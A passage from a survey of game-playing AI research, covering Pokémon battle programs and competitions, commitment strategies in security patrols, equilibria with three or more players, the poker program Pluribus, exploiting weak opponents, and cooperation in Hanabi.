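Since 2025 the busiest test of simultaneous moves has been Pokémon battling. Each player brings a team of six creatures. In the usual singles format, both players secretly choose from about nine options each turn, either attacking or switching to another creature. The choices have a rock-paper-scissors structure, because switching can weaken an expected attack, but an opponent who expects the switch can pick an attack that punishes it. Attacks can miss or do varying damage, and much of the opposing team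 stays hidden until it appears. Thousands of people play daily on the website Pokémon Showdown.

Early claims about programs' strength were hard to interpret. The language-model program PokéLLMon won 49% of its games on the ladder, but *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that the ladder pairs players of similar rating, so nearly everyone wins about half their games. Researchers therefore prefer GXE, the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen player on the ladder.

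*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that gave the field common opponents. It ran in the second half of 2025 on a separate server, so that programs would not disturb human players. One half was battling and the other was a speed contest in a role-playing game. For battling, the organisers published more than four million games reconstructed from human replays, 18 million games between programs, and 30 trained networks of different strengths. They kept some strong networks private so that teams could not qualify by resubmitting the public ones. Battles used two rule sets, "Gen 1 OU" and "Gen 9 OU", for the oldest and newest versions of the game, and the newest has far more possible positions.

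Teams played 35,000 battles over two weeks to qualify. The top eight in each rule set then met in knockout matches of up to 99 battles, which reduced the effect of luck. PA-Agent won the Gen 1 final 50–28. Its network chooses moves without search. It trained first on human games and then on games between programs, as its developers cut the human share from 100% to 10% over six rounds. They also chose its team by testing candidates against more than 50 others.

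Foul Play, by Patrick Mariglia, won the Gen 9 final 50–14 without training a network. It guesses the opponent's hidden details from what it has seen, such as how much damage an attack did, and samples many complete versions of the battle, much as the bridge program GIB did with hidden cards. It searches each version with decoupled UCB, a selection rule that need not reach equilibrium. According to *Foul Play*, Mariglia's account of the program, a custom evaluation function guides the search instead of random play.

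Teams that built on the organisers' reinforcement-learning programs took 13 of the 16 qualifying places. Porygon2AI, whose league training followed AlphaStar's, took eighth place in Gen 9. No language-model program qualified. Some ran out of time or fell back on simpler methods to avoid doing so, and the organisers have since opened a ranking with almost unlimited time. Speed does not explain the whole gap, because weaker models also tended to follow one small mistake with several more and lose games they could still have won. *PokéChamp* (2025) reports that its program, which combines a language model with minimax search, had reached roughly the top 10–30% of human players in early 2025.

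The organisers' best specialist program had a GXE of 82% against people in Gen 1 and 71% in Gen 9. Karten and colleagues judged their best programs competitive with top players but not superhuman.

Jaxcalibur, a program from August 2026, plays Random Battles, a Pokémon format in which the website deals both teams, so players need no team-building skill. It learned by self-play and uses the same kind of search rule as AlphaZero. Over three weeks it ranked first on the ladder about 20% of the time and reached a GXE of 95.3. One person, MichaelderBeste2, ranked first about half the time and reached 95.5. The developer's post, *Jaxcalibur*, gives the best previous program, Foul Play, a GXE of 88, while Karten and colleagues report over 90 for Foul Play. An earlier program by Wang, described in *Winning at Pokémon Random Battles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also combined search with self-play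 and peaked at eighth place on an older Random Battles ladder.

The second program, *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026), adapts the equilibrium methods of Student of Games to the official doubles format. Each player controls two creatures and has about 100 combined options per turn, so there are about 10,000 pairs of choices. Before the battle, each player secretly picks four of six creatures and which two to lead with. There are 90 ways to do this, and the program solves this stage as a 90 × 90 matrix game. Once the opponent's leads appear, at most six combinations of reserves remain possible. On each turn, the program uses CFR to solve a matrix game in which the opponent has a separate strategy for each combination, while the program has only one because the opponent's reserves are hidden. The method assumes that the opponent knows the program's reserves, which makes the program play more cautiously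 than necessary.

Chance was the other obstacle, because one attack can do 16 different amounts of damage and four attacks may happen in a turn. Yu wrote a battle simulator that follows all the outcomes at once and splits them only when the difference matters, for example when some amounts would knock out the target and others would not. Keeping at most 32 outcomes took 1 millisecond per pair of choices and covered 99.5% of the probability. Sampling 256 outcomes took 19 milliseconds and was less accurate.

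| Program | How it chooses | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-Agent | network only | programs, Gen 1 singles | won final 50–28 |
| Foul Play | search, no network | programs, Gen 9 singles | won final 50–14 |
| Jaxcalibur | network and search | people, Random Battles | first place for about 20% of three weeks |
| PokaiTrainer | network and equilibrium search | people, doubles | won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets |

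PokaiTrainer's opponents had an average rating of about 1,320, and its peak of 1,492 put it among the format's top 500. With 150 sets, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so it was probably better than these opponents, but it was well short of the best. Without search, its network lost even to a shallow search with a simple evaluation. The results show that a program can reach the top of a ladder without equilibrium search, probably in part because ladder opponents rarely get to study a program for long. Jaxcalibur's developer says the program becomes predictable in some situations, and Yu notes that strong players have beaten another doubles program by adapting over a few games. The results do not show that equilibrium search is worse for Pokémon, because doubles is a harder format and the programs have not played each other.

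In October 2026 Smogon, the fan community behind these rule sets, responded to the programs' success with *Initial policy on bots*. Smogon will require developers to register their programs, partly because it uses human players' ladder results to decide which creatures to ban.

### When one side must commit first

Sometimes one side does move first. Airport police, for example, have to set their patrols, and an attacker can watch for weeks before choosing a target. The side that commits is the leader and the other is the follower. In the first matrix game, a leader who committed to a fixed row would lose 1 per round, but announcing the 2/5 mixture would do no harm, since the opponent cannot gain from knowing it. A leader can never gain by committing in a zero-sum game, but it can when the players' interests partly coincide.

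In the next game, the first number in each pair is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader prefers top whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and chooses left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to bottom, the follower does better with right, and the leader gets 3. Committing to an even mixture of top and bottom does better still. The follower then averages 0.5 whether it chooses left or right, and if it breaks the tie by choosing right, the leader averages (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. The leader can avoid depending on that tie-break by playing top 49% of the time, which makes right strictly better for the follower and still earns the leader 3.49.

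A program can find the leader's best commitment by solving one linear programme for each of the follower's actions. Each finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action the follower's best reply, and the program keeps the best result. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* shows how to merge these into a single linear programme. It also gives a simple proof that the leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where a trusted third party may privately suggest an action to each player. These results hold for two players with known payoffs, and the calculation becomes much harder when the leader does not know which of many kinds of follower it faces.

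Security patrols are the best-known application. Suppose one patrol guards two terminals. An attacker gains 3 at the first or 1 at the second if the patrol is elsewhere, and nothing if it is there. Always guarding the first terminal lets the attacker gain 1 at the second. Dividing the time equally lets the attacker average 1.5 at the first. If the patrol guards the first terminal three quarters of the time, the attacker averages 0.75 at either terminal, which is the lowest the patrol can guarantee.

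Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California built programs on this principle. ARMOR began scheduling road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007. PROTECT began scheduling Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour in 2011 and later spread to other ports. PROTECT also replaced the assumption that an attacker always finds the best reply with a model in which attackers choose better options more often than worse ones.

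There is much better evidence that these schedules are unpredictable than that they improve safety. In simulations they beat uniform random patrols and earlier human schedules, but the simulations used the same kind of attacker and damage estimates as the programs, so the programs were bound to do well. In Boston, a Coast Guard team played attackers before and after PROTECT's introduction and judged that deterrence had improved. Their judgment didn't depend on the model, but it was the opinion of a few people who knew what they were evaluating. Attacks on any one airport or harbour are too rare for a comparison of rates, and nobody ran a trial that gave the new schedules to randomly chosen sites and not to others.

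The theory also depends on whether the attacker can see the patrols. If not, the game is simultaneous, and a commitment strategy might be wrong. Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues showed in 2011 that in many security games the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, so the police need not know whether the attacker is watching. The result requires that a patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them, which can fail when one patrol has to protect several targets on a fixed route.

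## Is an equilibrium the right target against several players, or against weak ones?

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a program the value of the game. Even with two players, equilibrium play can win far less from a weak opponent than a strategy designed to exploit that opponent's mistakes.

### Three lemonade stands

*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a game on a round island whose beach has twelve places, numbered like a clock. Three sellers choose places for their stands at the same time, and customers walk to the nearest stand. Each seller earns the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction, so the three always earn 24 in total.

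If the stands are at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, each seller earns 8 and nobody can earn more by moving alone, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. So are the three others with equal gaps, such as 1, 5 and 9 o'clock. Suppose Alice works out the first arrangement and goes to 12, Bob works out the second and goes to 1, and Candy works out a third (2, 6 and 10) and goes to 2. Bob is between the other two and earns 2, while they earn 11 each. All three followed an equilibrium, but the result is not one, since Bob would gain by moving. If each seller picks one of the four arrangements at random and then a random place in it, the stands end up evenly spaced once in 72 tries on average.

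In a two-player zero-sum game, players who choose their strategies from different equilibria still end up playing an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 1 has infinitely many equilibrium strategies and can choose any of them without knowing which equilibrium player 2 has in mind.

The lemonade game also has equilibria without equal gaps. Two sellers who stand directly opposite each other hold the third to 6, wherever the third goes, and share the other 18. In 2009 and 2010, nine teams a year entered programs in a competition of 100-round games. If all the programs had moved at random, two would have stood opposite each other in 22.9% of rounds. They did so in 67.6% of rounds in the first year and 96.7% in the second, and the ranking depended on how often a program belonged to such a pair and how much it earned there. In a trial before the competition, a program that never moved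 beat several sophisticated ones, probably because the others could easily arrange themselves around it. The successful programs settled on an equilibrium with a partner, which they could do only because they met many times.

### What self-play finds with more than two players

Finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one in a two-player game that is not zero-sum, and researchers know of no fast method for that. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and loses whatever the other two win in total. Solving the new game also solves the original. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) presents a method that always finds an exact equilibrium, up to rounding errors, and notes that CFR and fictitious play fail on some small three-player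 games.

Regret minimisation still leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium in these games. A player's average regret is how much more they could have earned per round by using the best single fixed strategy against everything the others did. If every player's average regret is small, the record of their joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a trusted third party draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from known probabilities, and no player gains by deciding before the draw to ignore it and play something else. A player might still gain by disobeying after hearing their own part, which the stricter correlated equilibrium rules out. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each player's part is drawn independently.

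CFR stores a separate average strategy for each player instead of this joint record. *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) uses a two-player game to show what can go wrong. The first number in each pair is player 1's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Right | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose choosing left always earns a player 1, while choosing right earns 1 if the other player also chooses right and 0 otherwise. If both players alternate together between left and right, each earns 1 every round and has no regret, because always choosing left would also have earned 1. But each player's average strategy is to choose left half the time. If they follow these averages independently, they mismatch half the time and each earns only 3/4 on average, so either would gain by always choosing left. Their joint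 play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium even though their average strategies don't form an equilibrium.

Celli and colleagues designed a version of CFR that keeps track of the combinations and does converge to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Researchers have defined many other forms of correlated play, and *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) cites a classification in which each form has its own learning methods. These ideas suit players who can coordinate before the game. They are less useful to a program playing poker with strangers, because nobody draws a combination for the whole table. For such a program, CFR's main theoretical guarantee is that it will learn to avoid dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

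### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. They aimed to beat top professionals consistently rather than to find an equilibrium, since no theoretical result shows that playing one would be wise with six players.

Like Libratus, Pluribus computed its blueprint by playing against itself with a sampling form of CFR. Early in training, it weighted iteration t by t, so after 1,000 iterations the first one, in which all players act at random, counts for about one part in 500,000 instead of one in 1,000. In 95% of iterations it also skipped most actions with extremely negative regret. In each betting round after the first, the blueprint sorts all card situations into 200 groups and treats the situations in a group as the same. In the second betting round, a group contains an average of 6,434 situations.

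Pluribus therefore plays from the blueprint only in the first betting round. From the second round on, it searches as follows.

1. For every player, including itself, estimate the probability of each of the 1,326 possible hands, given the actions so far.
2. Build a game tree from the start of the current betting round, with a few bet sizes. If three or more players began the second round, stop the tree at the next shared card or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. In later rounds, or with only two players, continue to the end of the hand.
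3. Wherever the tree stops early, let each remaining player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand.
4. Run CFR on this tree to find a strategy for every hand Pluribus might hold.
5. Look up the hand it actually holds and play the action that the strategy gives.

Step 3 is needed because every action in rock-paper-scissors does equally well against an opponent who keeps to the equilibrium, so a search that assumes such an opponent may always play rock. The search has to allow for an opponent who would switch to paper. In Pluribus, each player can continue with the blueprint or with a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, the program multiplies the probability of folding by five and rescales. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, this version folds 56%, calls 33% and raises 11%. Because opponents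 can switch between versions, an unbalanced strategy earns less in the search.

DeepStack's value networks and Libratus's searches to the end of the hand would both take far more computation with more players. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search before the end of the hand cut computation and memory by at least five orders of magnitude.

Steps 4 and 5 keep Pluribus's hand hidden. If Pluribus planned only for its actual cards, it might bet only with the best ones, and opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. By planning for all its possible hands together, it can mix in enough bluffs.

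The search is unsafe in the sense used for subgame solving, because step 1 assumes that opponents have played as Pluribus would have. Starting the tree at the beginning of the betting round reduces this risk, since opponents in the search can change their earlier actions in that round. Brown and Sandholm chose this method over safe alternatives because it tends to win more in practice and runs about four times faster. It is faster because players in six-player poker fold most hands immediately, and an unsafe search can ignore those hands.

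Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. Libratus used about a thousand times as many core-hours, although that figure includes experiments and play. During games, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors and took about 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself.

### The matches against professionals

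Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In both, they used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck, and each player started every hand with 100 big blinds.

| | Five professionals and one Pluribus | One professional and five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 13, taking turns | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, separately |
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
| Pay | $0.40 to $1.60 per hand, depending on results | $2,000 each, plus $2,000 for the better result |
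| Pluribus's advantage (mbb/hand) | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Standard error | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| Significance (one-tailed) | p = 0.028 | p = 0.014 |

In the first format, Pluribus won about as much as a strong professional usually does, even though its opponents were strong professionals. The size of its advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 97 mbb/hand. The test was one-tailed, meaning it checked only whether Pluribus was better, and a two-tailed test would have narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. The two formats together are more convincing, because the probability of results at least this good in both would be about 0.0004 if Pluribus had no edge.

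The results are weak evidence about individual players. *SpinGPT* (2025) notes that one top professional finished roughly even. However, AIVAT requires a player's strategy for every possible hand, which nobody knows for a human, so 10,000 hands are too few to separate the professionals' skill from their luck. In the second format, Elias lost 40 mbb/hand with a standard error of 22. Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20, a loss that is not significant on its own.

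Pluribus won although there is no proof that CFR or its search should work with six players. It may have won because most players fold early, so many of the difficult decisions involve only two or three people, but nobody has tested this explanation. Its success may not carry over to games where coordination matters more, such as the lemonade game.

The experiments also excluded collusion. Brown and Sandholm asked the professionals not to collude, which poker rules forbid. The five copies of Pluribus could not conspire against the human because they did not know who their opponents were and never adapted to them. An equilibrium does not protect a player against others who work together, because it only ensures that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. For example, if the lemonade stands are at 12, 4 and 8, Bob and Candy can move to 1 and 11, on either side of Alice. They then earn 11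 each instead of 8, and Alice falls to 2. Nobody knows how much two colluding professionals could have won from Pluribus. Other researchers cannot easily find out, because Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but withheld the program, since people play poker for money.

### A safety check for three or more players

Safe subgame solving guarantees that searching during play makes a two-player strategy no easier to exploit. The proof relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. With three players, one player's change of strategy can move money between the other two. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the searching player's new strategy wins one unit from the second player and loses one to the third. The searching player earns as much as before and detects no problem, but the second player now has a reason to change strategy,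 so the three strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

Li and Huang proved a limit on the damage such a search can do, measured by the increase in the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. After each search, their program calculates how much each opponent could gain from the new strategy in the rest of the hand, and uses this to bound the increase. If the bound is too high, the program keeps the blueprint instead.

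They tested this on three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, and counted a search as harmful if the measure rose by more than 0.02 of an ante.

| | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful searches, best response to the blueprint | 80% | 12% |
| Harmful searches, standard safe method for two players | 29% | 2% |
| Standard searches that the check accepted | 41% | 86% |
| Harmful searches that the check accepted | 0 | 0 |

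In Kuhn poker with six players, a search took 170 minutes and the check took 27 seconds. But the proof covers only searches that continue to the end of the game, so it does not yet apply to Pluribus's search when it stops early. It also bounds only how far the players' strategies together are from an equilibrium, not how much a player loses when several opponents play differently.

### How much equilibrium play gives up

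Pluribus, Libratus and DeepStack did not look for weaknesses in particular opponents. Kuhn poker illustrates how this can reduce a player's winnings. Suppose player 1 always bets the king, and player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. In equilibrium, player 2 calls a third of the time. The table gives player 2's average winnings per hand when the players otherwise follow an equilibrium.

| Player 2, holding the queen | Player 1 bluffs with a third of jacks | Player 1 bluffs with every jack | Player 1 never bluffs |
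|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a third of the time | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Always calls | 1/18 | 5/18 | −1/18 |

In equilibrium, player 1 bluffs with at most a third of jacks. Bluffing with every jack is a serious mistake, but a player 2 who plays the equilibrium earns nothing extra from it, because they call just often enough to make bluffing and checking equally good for player 1. A player 2 who notices the mistake and always calls wins five times as much, but loses if player 1 then stops bluffing.

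The same thing happened on a larger scale in *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), which created weak opponents for Leduc hold'em by distorting an equilibrium strategy only where it mixes several actions. One of them raised so often that a perfect opponent could have won 1.26 big blinds per hand against it. The equilibrium strategy won 0.018, as would be expected from luck alone.

To do better than an equilibrium strategy, a program needs a model of its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, counting how often each action occurs is enough. In poker, if a player bets and everyone else folds, the others never learn whether the bet was a bluff, so the program cannot tell which count to increase. According to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), existing methods fail to model even opponents who never change their strategy, including in small two-player games.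 One reason Brown and Sandholm gave for not adapting Pluribus to its opponents was that, outside small games, the known methods needed far more hands than a person does.

### Deviating with a limit on the loss

A program can protect itself against a wrong model by assuming that the model is right only some of the time. In 2007 Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced the restricted Nash response, which is the solution to a modified game where the opponent must play as the model predicts with probability p and otherwise plays freely. If p is 0, the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model. In the Kuhn example, if the model predicts a bluff with every jack, player 2 starts calling with every queen once p exceeds 1/3, because the predicted bluffs then make calling profitable even if the free opponent never bluffs.

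Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found that setting p to 0.5 against one strongly flawed opponent in Leduc hold'em kept 46% of the gain from a full best response, with only 6% of its exploitability. They built a program that uses this method while it plays.

1. Count the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
2. Treat a habit as real only if its frequency differs from equilibrium by more than ten percentage points, even allowing for chance. The probability of any false alarm in the whole match is at most 5%.
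3. Build a model with the smallest deviations that fit the evidence.
4. Compute restricted responses for several values of p, and calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from each.
5. Play a response only if this loss is within a budget set in advance. Otherwise lower p.

Because of step 5, a bad model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot raise its expected loss above the budget, even against an opponent who adapts. Across 24 scripted opponents, the program gained 6.2 times as much as a more cautious one that waited for strong evidence and then switched strategy completely. A third program, which used the same model but sometimes played a full best response and otherwise an equilibrium strategy, was exploitable for 13.6 times the budget. It played the best response for whole hands, so it had all of that strategy's weaknesses in those hands, while a restricted response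 hedges at each decision.

The method has only been tested in two-player games small enough for step 4 to be exact. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, short matches often gave too little evidence to confirm any habit, so the program gained little.

### Programs that learn to exploit

Other researchers train a neural network to recognise an opponent's weaknesses from earlier hands and exploit them. StratFormer first learned to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy, then learned to shift towards best responses, shifting further against weaker opponents. Against 12 opponents it had not trained on, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did. Most of this gain came from one opponent that raised far too often, against which it gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain was about 0.04. It did worse than equilibrium play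 against four of the 12, including the three closest to equilibrium.

AlphaExploitem, by Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), reads the full record of previous hands instead of summary statistics. It trained against its own past versions and a set of hand-written weak players, such as ones that nearly always raise or nearly always fold. Murgoci and colleagues tested it with and without access to the previous hands. The table gives its average winnings in big blinds per hand.

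| Game and opponents | With previous hands | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc hold'em, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn poker, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc hold'em, about half of the winnings therefore came from adapting to the opponent, and this ability carried over to new opponents. In Kuhn poker, much less of it carried over. The new opponents were crude, though, and nearly all of them kept the same strategy throughout.

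In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy, and StratFormer lost only 0.05 big blinds per hand to one. Neither result shows that these programs are safe from exploitation, because an equilibrium strategy does not try to exploit its opponents. A better test would be an opponent that pretends to be weak and then switches strategy, or one trained to beat them.

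There is less evidence from full-size poker. *CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, combined an opponent model with an equilibrium-style strategy and an exploitative one for two-player no-limit hold'em. The program did not beat Slumbot, a former computer champion, but one version won considerably more than Slumbot did from clearly flawed opponents.

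## How do programs cooperate when partners know different things?

Players who share a payoff never need to bluff or randomise, and they lose nothing if their partners can predict them. Cooperation is hard because every action both changes the state of the game and gives partners information about what the player knows. That information depends on a code for interpreting actions, and usually a great many codes work equally well.

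### Hints in Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of cooperation between players who know different things. Players see everyone's cards but their own. For each of five colours, the deck has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card it places, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all of one partner's cards of a chosen colour or number. The team regains a token when it discards a card or completes a stack. It loses one of its three lives for each wrong play, and scores 0 if it loses all three.

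Two players can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi. Naming the colour and number of all 25 cards they need would take 50 hints if each one pointed out a single card, so hints have to convey more than they literally state.

Suppose the yellow 1 is on the table, the red stack is empty, and Bob holds another yellow 1 and a red 1. Alice could point out his 1s, but that would mark the useless yellow card too. Instead, she tells him which card is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if Bob takes the hint literally, the card has about a 3 in 10 chance of being playable. But if both understand that a player names a card's colour only when it can be played now, Bob knows to play it.

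Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack has reached 1, the red stack is still empty, and Cathy, who plays after Bob, holds a red 2. Alice tells Cathy that she has a 2. Cathy will assume it is the white 2 and play it. Bob can see that it is red and doesn't fit yet, so he reasons that Alice's hint makes sense only if he has the red 1, presumably as his newest card. He plays it, Cathy's red 2 then fits, and Alice has used one token to get two cards played.

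People can work out these moves by guessing what a partner meant at each step, but a program can use a code that doesn't depend on such guesses. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, borrows its code from logic puzzles about coloured hats. The advice to a player is to play or discard one of four cards, so HatBot numbers the eight possibilities 0 to 7. The player giving the hint works out the best advice for each of the four partners, adds up the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8. Each remainder has its own kind of hint, since a player can hint a colour or a number to any of the four partners, which makes eight kinds.

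If the advice for the four partners is 3, 5, 0 and 6, the sum is 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. The third partner can see the other three hands and work out that their advice is 3, 5 and 6. Those numbers also add up to 14, so the third partner's own number must be 0. The other partners find their numbers the same way, so one token is enough to advise all four. There are 40,320 ways to match the eight remainders to the eight kinds of hint, and any of them works as long as all the players use the same one.

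The best play can be hard to compute even when partners share a goal. Bard and colleagues point out that a team can get stuck in an equilibrium where nobody gives useful hints and nobody pays attention to hints, since changing only one of these habits doesn't help. A program that tries one new signal at a time will see it fail because its partner does not yet understand it. Bard and colleagues also cite a proof by Bernstein and colleagues that solving problems of this general kind takes exponential time in the worst case, unlike solving two-player zero-sum games.

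### Higher scores with a familiar partner

Researchers first focused on self-play, in which copies of one program make up the whole team. In 2019 hand-written programs were mostly ahead. Bard and colleagues trained a standard learning program on 20 billion turns, which took roughly 100 years of processor time. It averaged 22.73 with two players and 16.80 with five. The hand-written SmartBot averaged 22.99 with two, and WTFWThat, whose code is related to HatBot's, averaged 24.89 with five.

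The exception was the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), a learning program that averaged 23.92 with two players. It tracks the same kind of public belief that ReBeL later used for poker. Each player knows the rule the other follows, so an action eliminates every hand that would have led to a different action. If the rule is "discard unless your partner has a playable card", the partner learns from a discard that they have none. BAD always uses a rule that gives one definite action for each hand, because actions chosen at random would reveal less. It explores by trying different rules.

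A simpler successor, SAD, reached about 24. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) describes the next advance, SPARTA, which added search on top of SAD's learned policy. Like Ataraxos, SPARTA samples the hidden cards and tries the legal actions with its learned policy, but it then simply picks the action with the best average score. Its two-player average was 24.61, according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). Search carries a risk in cooperative games that it doesn't carry in chess, because a partner who still interprets the searcher's actions by the old policy may draw the wrong conclusion from an unexpected one. If only one player searches, the simulated games already include the partner's mistaken reaction, but if both search, each has to account for the other's search.

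Ataraxos uses the same search in Hanabi as in Stratego, with 10,000 simulated games per decision, all played to the end. It takes only one limited step away from its trained policy, which probably helps its partners keep interpreting its moves correctly. Its score rose with each additional player who searched. The table compares it with WTFWThat and with earlier learning programs. For the earlier learning programs, the two-player figure is SPARTA's, and the others come from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025).

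| Players | Ataraxos, no search | Ataraxos, all players searching | Perfect games (all searching) | Earlier learning program | WTFWThat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 78% | 24.61 | 19.45 |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 90% | 24.76 | 24.20 |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 88% | 24.59 | 24.83 |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 58% | 24.09 | 24.89 |

Even small gains matter here because some deals make 25 impossible and the last fractions of a point are the hardest to get. With two players, search raised the share of perfect games from 70% to 78%. Training took only two days on one graphics processor for each policy network and another day for each belief network. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* reports a new state of the art for every number of players. That is true of programs that learn, but with five players WTFWThat is still well ahead, with a perfect score in 91.5%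 of its games.

### Two programs that have never met

All these scores come from teams of identical copies. Researchers use cross-play to test programs with unfamiliar partners, pairing programs from separate training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 versions of SAD that averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pair, a player named the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the partner took it to mean "play your second". Three such misunderstandings lose the game and reduce the score to zero. The problem gets worse with more players. In tests by Forkel and colleagues, a standard learning method's score fell from 24.51 with copies of itself to 15.45 in cross-play with two players, and from 24.59 to 0.31 with four.

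Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem and their remedy with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten identical-looking levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two separate runs pick the same one only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Two strangers who reason about each other should both choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

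Their method, other-play, makes a program learn this by scrambling labels that don't matter, such as the names of the colours in Hanabi. In each training game, every player sees the colours under its own random permutation, one of 120 possible. A code such as "blue means discard" then fails, because the partner sees a different colour. Other-play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Hu and colleagues also trained the network to predict which of its own cards were playable, which encourages it to rely on hard information. This gave a cross-play score of 17.65 alone and 22.07 combined with other-play, and self-play scores barely fell.

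Other-play needs a list of the symmetries in advance, and it removes only codes that depend on them. Hu and colleagues found a program that still learned to treat any colour hint as meaning "play your fifth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that other-play does not reliably choose between solutions that are equally good but incompatible. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the resulting method was optimal for the formal version of the problem. They then concluded that the formal version was wrong, because programs that have never met are supposed to cooperate without an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

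In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) try to prevent these codes by training a program to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had acted at random, while expecting sensible play from then on. The program then takes a hint that a card is green to mean only that the card is green.

A small game illustrates this. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob earns the team 10 points for a right guess and loses it 10 for a wrong one, or he can decline to guess for 0.5. In self-play, half the runs learn that "on" means dog and half learn that it means cat, so partners from different runs score 10 or −10 depending on whether their conventions match. An off-belief Bob interprets Alice's actions as if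 she had chosen them at random, so he learns nothing about the pet from the light. He therefore declines to guess, and signalling with the light is worth only 0.5. Showing him the pet is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so every Alice trained this way does that.

Older methods that build up reasoning in levels don't find this solution, because their first level treats the partner's future actions as random too. Alice would then pay 5 to show the pet to someone who ignores it, so she takes the 1 and ends the game.

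In Hanabi, off-belief learning produced a program that used no conventions and averaged almost 21 points. Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure, training each new level to interpret past actions as if the level below had taken them. The second level, for example, assumes that a partner's hints are literally useful. They proved that each level has only one solution, so separate runs should reach the same strategy, though in practice small errors accumulate.

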